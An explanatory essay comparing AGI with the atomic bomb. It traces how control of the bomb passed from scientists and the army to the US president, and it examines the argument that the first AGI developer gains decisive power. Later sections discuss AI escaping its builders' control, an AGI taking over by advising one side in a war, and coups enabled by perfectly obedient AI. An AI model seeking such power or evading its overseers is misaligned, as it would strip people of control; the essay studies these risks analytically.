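# AGI and the atomic bomb: the comparison, and the power it gives to whoever builds AGI

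## What is being compared: AGI, the atomic bomb and the people who build them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies have set out to build it. Technologists, investors and US government bodies often compare AGI to the atomic bomb, which the United States developed in secret during the Second World War and dropped on two Japanese cities in August 1945. Those who make the comparison usually argue that whoever builds AGI first will hold decisive power, so it matters a great deal who that is.

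Both halves of that argument are ambiguous. "AGI is like the bomb" can be a claim about danger, power, the value of being first, or how to organise the work. "Whoever builds AGI" can mean a group of scientists, a company, its chief executive or a state. The history of the bomb helps clarify both, because the people who designed it did not pay for it, and neither they nor the army that ran the project gained the right to decide on its use.

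### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002. People still disagree about how good a system has to be to count as AGI. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, while a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them.

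The top of that scale overlaps with superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The difference matters for any argument about power, because a company with AGI in the weaker sense has, in effect, a very large staff of capable and cheap workers, while one with a superintelligence might have inventions that no human rival could match or even understand.

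Writers often treat human-level AI and superhuman AI as the same thing, though they are different machines. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI first as systems as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, then as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". People who expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI usually base this on an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability grows rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

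A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The advantage is relative, so if two countries build equally good AGI in the same week, neither has it over the other, however powerful the systems are. Even a country with a long lead could fall short of dominance if its rivals could still hurt it badly.

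### How the United States built the bomb

In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. The physicist Leo Szilard was among those who feared that Germany would use it to build a weapon. In August 1939 he and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and had Albert Einstein sign it. The letter warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and urged the United States to stockpile uranium ore and speed up research on chain reactions.

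In February 1940 the US Navy gave Columbia University only $6,000, most of which Szilard and Enrico Fermi spent on graphite. The push for a larger effort came from Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, give or take a factor of ten, which a bomber could carry. The British sent their findings to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee locked them in a safe. The findings reached influential Americans only after the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant visited in August 1941. Roosevelt approved a faster programme that October and gave the job to the army, because it had more experience than the navy of managing large construction projects.

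General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed the Manhattan Project from 1942, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people. Its scientists tested the first device on 16 July 1945, and American aircrews bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

Los Alamos received about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money, although it dominates the popular story. The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to the table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the main plants enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of that, and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, for another 21%. Raw materials and heavy-water plants bring the share spent on plants and material to just over 90%.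 Most of the total went on construction. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein concluded that the bomb was arguably a project of industrial production more than one of scientific research.

Wellerstein also uses this to explain why Germany never came close to building a bomb. Germany never turned its laboratory knowledge into an industrial programme. Its physicists were behind on several points, but not hopelessly. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, "but if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic ..."

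That dependence limited the scientists' control over the bomb. Szilard helped start the project, but no group of physicists could have paid for Oak Ridge. By the time the scientists had something worth controlling, they had not worked independently for years.

### How control passed to the president

Harry Truman knew nothing of the Manhattan Project as vice president. He became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, and on 25 April Groves and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed him. In a memorandum written for the briefing, Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. In *All the King's Weapons*, a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) sees this as support for historians who think Truman inherited the decision more than he made it.

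Groves wrote the order for the strikes in July 1945, and Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Truman assented informally and signed no strike order. Groves later called the president's decision "one of noninterference", as quoted in *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an article on The President and the Bomb, a website about the history of nuclear command. Britain had a more formal say than Truman, because the Quebec Agreement of 1943 barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb on a third country without each other's consent.

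Truman took charge of the bomb's use only after Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves told Marshall that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. Marshall answered that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

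Congress then transferred the weapons from the army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the commission produced all atomic weapons and kept custody of them unless the president directed it to transfer them to the armed forces. Congress did not specify in the Act who could order their use, but civilian custody gave Truman control in practice because the military could not drop bombs it did not have. The armed forces repeatedly asked for the weapons. Truman gave them no complete weapons until 1951 and never let them hold more than nine.

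The written rule came later still, in September 1948. As late as that May, Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked who in the government had the power to authorise an atomic attack, and listed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acting on their own initiative, as one possible answer. NSC-30, a National Security Council paper, settled the matter by reserving the decision for "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

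This is the origin of sole authority, the US president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. A president may consult advisers and may authorise commanders in advance to act in certain circumstances. If the president is incapacitated, the power passes to a successor. The secretary of defense does not have to agree to a launch, though many people believe otherwise.

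No statute says that only the president can authorise the bomb's use. The Truman White House announced in 1950 that this was so "by law", but The President and the Bomb points out that the announcement was wrong. Defenders now cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, an argument made only after the president already had this power. In 1962 John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that "history had given him this power."

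Historians differ on why Truman wanted this authority. Knight-Boyle emphasizes that he had been left out of the planning, and reads his later insistence that the final decision was his as almost insecure. The website attributes it to his fear that the military would treat the atomic bomb as one more weapon. The record better supports the second explanation, since Truman gave that reason himself during the custody dispute, telling the commission's chairman in 1948 that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". In both explanations, the arrangement was one man's response to past events, not a system designed in advance, and it outlasted the reasons for it. Dwight Eisenhower's administration gradually returned custody of the weapons to the military, but every president since Truman has kept the authority. They kept it even though most of them, according to CSIS's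 *A Sobering Duty*, were horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war.

### Oppenheimer and Truman

Oppenheimer met Truman in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. He wanted international regulation of atomic energy, to head off an arms race with the Soviet Union. Truman thought of the bomb as a matter of national security. He asked when the Soviets would have one, and when Oppenheimer answered that he did not know, Truman supplied his own answer: "Never." (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.)

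At some point Oppenheimer said something to Truman about blood on his hands, or on the scientists' hands. Truman's reply is the best-known part of the story and the least certain. The historian Bill Black's *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023) compares the surviving accounts. The two best sources, both from 1946, are a memorandum in which Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist and the journal of David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who heard Truman say of the exchange, "I told him the blood was on my hands". Black thinks Truman probably never offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands, though some later accounts say he did. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official at the time of the meeting, told journalists in 1969 that Truman had said to him, "He didn't set that bomb off. I did." Acheson wrongly claimed to have been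 in the room, but he may well have heard the line from Truman later.

Christopher Nolan included the handkerchief in his 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, and people now cite the scene in arguments about AI. Erik Torenberg, of the venture capital firm a16z, opens *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) with it and calls it one of the film's most historically grounded pieces of dialogue. Whether or not there was a handkerchief, Truman believed that he, not the man who had led the bomb's design, was responsible for the bomb and had authority over it.

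Later events are better evidence about power than one awkward conversation. In May 1946 Oppenheimer wrote to Truman to oppose a plan to test atomic bombs on warships. He argued that the tests would teach little that a laboratory could not, and that the timing was bad for plans to eliminate atomic weapons. Truman forwarded the letter to Acheson with the "cry baby" note, and the navy held the tests at Bikini Atoll that July. Other scientists had already given up on private persuasion. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023), the chairman of the new Federation of American Scientists wrote to the advertising industry in February 1946 for help in reaching the public. The Atomic Energy Commission had one scientist among its members when it was formed. In 1954, under a later chairman, the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

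So the bomb's builders could still advise the government, and they had a good deal of prestige. Some had direct access to the president. But the government decided what to do with the weapons. The builders had no legal control over them, and once the plants were running, the government could continue the work without any one of them.

### Four claims in one comparison

People who say that AGI is like the atomic bomb may mean any of four things:

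- AGI is as dangerous as the bomb. It could kill people on the scale of a nuclear war, by design or by accident.
- AGI changes the balance of power as much as the bomb did. States that have it will stand in a new relation to states that do not, and to each other.
- The first to have AGI wins. The lead itself is worth so much that whoever comes second has lost.
- People should build or govern AGI the way they built or governed the bomb, for instance through a large state programme or under strict public control.

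Anyone can hold one of these views and reject the rest. For example, someone can think that AGI is very dangerous but will leave the balance of power between the great powers roughly unchanged. The political scientist James Fearon takes this position in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which each of two nuclear states can devastate the other whatever the other does first. But he thinks AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people.

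A TIME article on the fears of AI leaders describes future AI systems that could flip the global balance of power overnight by creating novel weapons of mass destruction or covertly hacking a country's nuclear arsenal. A recipe for a new weapon that leaked to everyone would make the world more dangerous without favouring anyone in particular. A way to disable an enemy's missiles, however, would shift power sharply towards whoever had it, possibly without killing anyone. Fearon disagrees about the second possibility.

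A technology can also change the balance of power without giving a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first. The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, and how much it gained from them is a question for historians. But nuclear weapons kept shaping relations between the United States and the Soviet Union for decades after both had them, when neither could dominate the other. AGI could matter enormously to world politics and still give little lasting benefit to whoever had it a year before everyone else.

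Building AGI first would be valuable even if the AGI were perfectly safe and obedient, because it might give its owner a decisive advantage by doing more and better research than anyone else could.

The claim about method is the least definite of the four. Someone who believes that the first to build AGI wins could want a government project, a private project run by a company they trust, or a treaty under which nobody builds it. People who agree that the race is dangerous can also disagree about what to do. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the Perry World House collection, both see serious risks in it. Kreps thinks the risks lie in the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when rivals may miscalculate, and argues that faster development could make things more stable. Brundage thinks rapid development is the problem because it drives developers to cut corners.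 "Govern it like the bomb" could also mean several different policies. Within about three years, the United States tried army control, then civilian custody, then a written rule that left the decision to the president. Oppenheimer pressed for international control during this time, but the United States never adopted it.

Three uses of the comparison show how much these meanings differ. On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces the message. Musk was making a claim about danger, and he concluded from it only that people should be very careful.

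In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission used the atomic bomb project as a model to copy and emphasized getting AGI first.

A year later, President Donald Trump invoked the Manhattan Project without mentioning AGI. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The effort is a computing platform, run by the Department of Energy, for using AI in scientific research. Trump did not claim in the order that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. He also gave the effort no defined budget, as Scientific American noted, so urgency is most of what the two projects have in common.

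### Who counts as the developer

The argument that "whoever builds AGI will hold decisive power" changes with the meaning of "whoever".

If "the developer" means the scientists, the history of the bomb counts against the argument that building AGI gives the developer power over it. Scientists built the bomb, but others decided how to use it. An AI researcher who joins a project to influence how people use AGI is betting that its designers, unlike the bomb's, will keep some control over its use, and has to explain what that control would be.

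The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for AGI built by a company, because no company ever owned an atomic bomb. Firms such as DuPont built plants for the Manhattan Project as contractors, and the bombs belonged to the government. AI companies own their models and sell access to them. Torenberg imagines a comparable company in mid-1945, the McBombalds Corporation, which has two atomic bombs ready and offers Truman conditional access. It will stage a demonstration for Japanese observers, or ship a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near any population centre. The company keeps its own arsenal and can turn off the kill switch on those bombs. Torenberg wrote this during a dispute over the US military's access to the models of the AI company Anthropic. He concludes that anyone who objects to government control must explain why someone else deserves the power.

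The demand is fair, and ownership would have given Oppenheimer the bargaining power he lacked in October 1945, a point that is harder to see in the real history than in the story. But the story assumes that AGI is a finished weapon with one obvious use, and that only the president and the company could hold it. A reader who doubts either assumption can accept everything Torenberg says about McBombalds without drawing the same conclusion about AI companies.

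The chief executive is a separate case from the company, because a chief executive may not control how the company's power is used. The nearest equivalent in the Manhattan Project was Groves, who had great freedom in running it but still answered to Stimson and Marshall. His control of the project ended when the Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. Whether the head of an AI company is in a stronger position than Groves was depends on who can overrule or dismiss them.

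If a state builds AGI, there is still the question of who within the government controls it. In July 1945, Groves, Marshall and Stimson in practice controlled the American bomb, and the new president did not interfere. Three years later, the president alone could order an atomic attack and nobody could lawfully stop him, although the technology had changed little. In polling that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president having that authority, so even people who want their own country to build AGI first may care a good deal about which official would command it.

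The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation involves at least two of these developers. Its goal is American leadership in AGI, which suggests that the state would be the developer. But the means include multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with a top-priority defence rating for their supplies. If such a programme succeeded, the United States might have AGI as it had the bomb in 1945, or it might rely on a company to supply it.

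## The case that the first to build AGI gains decisive power

The belief that the first to build AGI will dominate everyone else rests on five premises:

1. AGI can do AI research.
2. The leader's progress therefore speeds up, and its lead over rivals widens.
3. A large enough lead becomes military and economic superiority, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's AGI, or stop the project, in time.
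5. The developer controls what it has built.

Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the argument to call for urgent American action in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says a state might win such dominance but warns against trying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view the "dominance doctrine" and breaks it into similar steps.

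The conclusion is much stronger than the claim that some possible AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats as a separate, theoretical thesis. The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

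Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of AGI, since AI research is intellectual work that people do on computers. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In his essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner adds that AI research doesn't need robots or wet laboratories, because the work consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results.

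AGI might do most of this work but not all of it, which would limit how much research speeds up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster. Aschenbrenner accepts this point. He expects progress to run at about three times its old pace once AI can do more than 90% of the job, and guesses that the remaining work will delay full automation by a couple of years.

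Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. At 2024 prices, these would produce about a trillion tokens an hour (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that output would match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers a leading company had.

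Aschenbrenner infers that this roughly million-fold rise in labour would speed up research only tenfold, enough to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He expects a much smaller rise in pace than in labour mainly because the automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than people had. His friend James Bradbury makes this objection more strongly. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier, which Bradbury attributes to the academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most of the academics were working on other things, and that outsiders do not know enough about the companies' methods to improve them.

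The explosion keeps going only if each tenfold improvement makes the next one less than ten times harder. Aschenbrenner calculates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. He concludes that research produces enough progress to sustain itself. But he says that the computing power used in training grew about as fast as the efficiency of the algorithms. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, the extra staff produced less of it, and a hundred million more researchers with the same chips would achieve less than he expects.

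Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" for AI research done by a population of AI systems without human help. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for what happens if the recursion goes fast enough and does not soon level off. Someone can therefore accept premise 1, and even expect a recursion, without expecting an explosion.

### How a lead widens

Bostrom models an intelligence explosion with two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. People supply nearly all the effort at first. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined.

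In one of his illustrations, *I* is the system's capability, *c* is a constant amount of human effort, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises:

- while only people contribute, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*
- once the system contributes too, d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

The first equation gives steady exponential growth, and Bostrom chooses *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. Under the second, the next doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months, when the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom does not predict this, and notes that physical limits would prevent it. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential, and if it rises in proportion to capability, a system working on itself improves by the same amount each year.

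A faster pace of research makes a lead worth more, even if the lead gets no longer. A company that follows the same path six months later stays six months behind, but at ten times the old pace, those six months are worth five years of ordinary research. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

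Bostrom argues that whether the first project gains decisive power depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence, a transition he calls the takeoff. He finds that the gap between first and second place in six Cold War technology races ranged from one month to five years. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

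Suppose a takeoff of intermediate speed lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader reaches superintelligence after 12 months, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks those three months would be enough for the leader to disable the competition.

This partly answers the common objection that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out this objection in order to dispute it. Bostrom's scenario needs only growth that speeds up, not a sudden jump. But it does need the rival to lack the leader's help. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book,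 pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

The gap also widens only temporarily. When the leader nears whatever limits exist on software and chips, its followers begin to catch up, so the leader has to turn its lead into something more durable before then.

### From a lead in AI to military superiority

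Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for premise 3 is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts its dead at 292 and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000.

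He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligent researchers would fit a century of military technology into less than a decade. This supports his claim for the longer leads, since at ten times the usual pace, two years would produce 20 years of progress. Six months would produce only five, so he needs a different argument for his claim that a lead of mere months might be enough. He suggests that the first superintelligences could win without new arsenals, for instance by disabling an enemy's armed forces through hacking.

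The Gulf War shows that better technology can defeat a force of equal size, a point some critics of the argument underrate. But the coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained with, whereas a lead in research produces designs that still have to be built. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn designs into weapons quickly, though he allows for a delay of a few years in robotics. The war is also a limited precedent for decisive power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in power after losing.

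To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to take away that power's second strike, its ability to retaliate with a devastating nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers on land, drones the size of mice could sabotage them, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. As a present-day example of missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped "99%". If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

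Hendrycks and colleagues divide the possible advantages into two tiers. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leading state's will. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Writers who cite drones, hacking and better sensors usually make a good case for subnuclear dominance but a much more speculative one for strategic monopoly. Contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all.

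Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that the leap in military capability would have to be sudden. If it were gradual, other states would notice and keep up.

The economic half of premise 3 has a problem, because a large economic lead would take years to build, and rivals may well develop their own AGI in that time. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more. After ten years of 30% growth, a country's economy would be about 11 times the size of one that started level with it and grew at 2%.

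### Copying, sabotage and control

AI may be much easier to steal than a bomb factory. A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and a thief with enough chips could run the model. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms or weights, and might then overtake the United States by being less cautious. He concludes that the companies must secure their work and that the state should take charge of it. Until that happens, his own account is a reason to doubt premise 4.

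Bostrom gives two reasons the leader's advances might not spread to its competitors. A competitor that is too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. And a project staffed by AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

Rivals who cannot copy the leader may try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to do this, from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leader. If spies can steal its work, rivals will keep pace, and if they cannot, rivals have a reason to use force. The leader escapes this dilemma only if its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, do not know how far it has got, or think they are about to win themselves.

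Premise 5 has the least support among these writers. Bostrom thinks that a project with the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but adds that "the more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself", so the machine might prevail against its builders as well as everyone else. Amadori and colleagues say that the dominance doctrine and the "extinction doctrine" differ over control. Adherents of both expect the same rapid progress, but those of the extinction doctrine think people will lose control of the result. Hendrycks and colleagues call losing control "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed recursion.

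Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid growth needed for a decisive military advantage also makes AI hardest to control. Control methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and its builders would have little time to devise new ones. Slower progress would give them that time, but it would also give rivals more time. So if expecting an intelligence explosion makes someone more confident of premises 2 and 4, it should also make them less confident of premise 5. I. J. Good's scenario therefore supports the claim that superintelligence will be powerful much better than it supports the claim that its builder will be.

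### What the bomb comparison supports

The atomic bomb is the best precedent for part of premise 3. It shows that a secret research programme can, within a few years, give one state a weapon that changes its position relative to every other state, as happened with the United States in 1945. How much control the bomb gave the United States over its rivals is a separate question.

Aschenbrenner also uses the comparison to explain why the step from AGI to superintelligence matters. He regards the atomic bomb of 1945 as a more efficient way to bomb a city, since hundreds of aircraft had done comparable damage to Tokyo with ordinary bombs. The hydrogen bomb came seven years later, was a thousand times more powerful, and could annihilate a country. Similarly, he says, AGI would be a more efficient version of what people already know, while superintelligence would be something new. On this view,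 being first to AGI matters mainly because it gives a head start on superintelligence.

But people designed the hydrogen bomb, and owning a hundred atomic bombs did not speed up the research. The comparison therefore cannot support premises 1 and 2, and the history of American nuclear weapons is evidence against premise 2. By Bostrom's figures, the Soviet lag behind the United States shrank from 49 months for the fission bomb to 36 months for the fusion bomb and four months for the intercontinental missile.

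Premise 4 also did not hold for the atomic bomb, since Soviet spies took key information from the Manhattan Project. Premise 5 has no real parallel, because a bomb cannot plan against its owner.

Aschenbrenner also compares the intelligence explosion to the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, he could not convince anyone that it mattered. Even after the discovery of fission, most physicists thought it prudent to play the idea down. This history is a fair warning against relying on experts' sense of what is absurd. But it is not evidence that AI research will behave like uranium, which experiments showed could sustain a chain reaction.

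### From a country to a company or a person

Most of this argument concerns states. A company or person would gain decisive power only if that company or person, and not just someone in the same country, controlled the system, and if no stronger authority could take the system away before it became decisive.

Bostrom warns against confusing the size of the group that builds a system with the size of the group that controls it. He traces control of the atomic bomb past the scientists and the military to the American electorate, which was about a tenth of the world's adults at the time. He expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. But he allowed that they might not notice in time, and wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard. In 2024 a US government commission recommended a crash programme to build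 AGI, so government inattention is now a weaker reason to expect a company to escape nationalisation.

Commenting in Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a company could outgrow the state. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Long before that, he thought, a government would be more likely to confiscate the firm's assets than the firm to seize anyone else's. The leading AI companies now spend many times a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller gain in productivity, but governments are also more likely to notice them. Christiano made an exception for a fast and unexpected jump, in which a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% after the world revalued what the company had.

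Grace wrote that the United States might have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, but that a small group inside the project could hardly have done so. Bostrom's account of conspiracies helps explain why. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the other 25, and 20 of the 35 to the other 15, so each of them has good reason to defend the existing rules. Groves needed thousands of people to obey him, and they would have stopped if he had tried to use the bomb for himself.

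AI that obeys one person would remove this protection. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator whose robotic army and police are perfectly obedient and so would never mutiny. He has the Chinese Communist Party in mind, but the argument also applies to people who are not heads of state. Katzke and Futerman apply it to the United States. A company, a project leader or a branch of the security services that controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

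Aschenbrenner, too, says in his essay on superintelligence that whoever controls it could quite possibly overthrow the US government. His precedent is Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards. Other members of the reading group objected that Cortés had large numbers of local allies and that European diseases killed his enemies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AGI would also find human allies, and might take over by advising one side in a war between people. He is right that allies make a small group's victory more plausible, but they also make it slower and more visible than a victory by technology alone, which gives a government more chances to intervene.

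A state that builds superintelligence already has an army and the legal power to seize property. A company has neither, so it would have to gain its advantage in secret, faster than officials could react, or with their help. The case that a company or a person could gain decisive power therefore depends even more on a rapid intelligence explosion than the case for a country does. It also depends on the company or person keeping control of the system throughout.

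### The weaker version

Even if several of the premises failed, the first developer would still gain a lot. A weaker version of the argument says that being first brings large but temporary influence: high revenue, a military edge that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and a large say in the rules for everyone who comes after. This version requires only that AGI be very useful and do more or less what its owner wants, and that rivals take months or years to match it, so it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

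RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to the US Senate, describes two ways AGI could upset the balance of power. It could suddenly provide a "wonder weapon", such as the means for a "splendid first cyber strike", or it could shift power more broadly as armed forces gain access to it and adopt it at scale. In the second case, a country that adopts AGI well may gain more than the country that invented it. Katzke and Futerman likewise think that a state's advantage from AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, might come from spreading it through the economy rather than from leading its development.

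Much of policy depends on which version is true. A government that believes the strong version may accept grave risks to be first, because it expects second place to be permanent. If only the weak version holds, coming second means some years at a disadvantage, which states have often endured. Officials may not know which version holds. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what would follow if China reached AGI before an American company. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage.

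The belief that the first country to build AGI gains decisive power can also do harm if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the danger of an all-out race comes from states expecting the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. They advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whichever country builds AGI first. This advice makes sense only if a country can survive coming second, which believers in the strong version of the claim deny.

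## The case that a trustworthy company should build AGI first

Several founders of the leading AI companies feared that AGI would be catastrophic, and gave this as a reason to build it themselves. They reasoned that nobody can stop AGI, so someone will build it and gain great power. Because only some of the possible developers are careful and well-intentioned, they concluded that those developers should build it first.

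This argument requires only that the company be better than whoever would otherwise build AGI first, even if none of the developers deserves the power. It also works if being first brings only temporary influence, because other companies may copy the leader's habits during that time.

Emails between OpenAI's founders show them reasoning this way in private and then using the same argument against each other. The emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them from the court case and the company's own posts. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, to rebut Musk, so the commentary there gives only OpenAI's side of the dispute.

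### A "Manhattan Project for AI"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory.

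Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked. The group would support all regulation.

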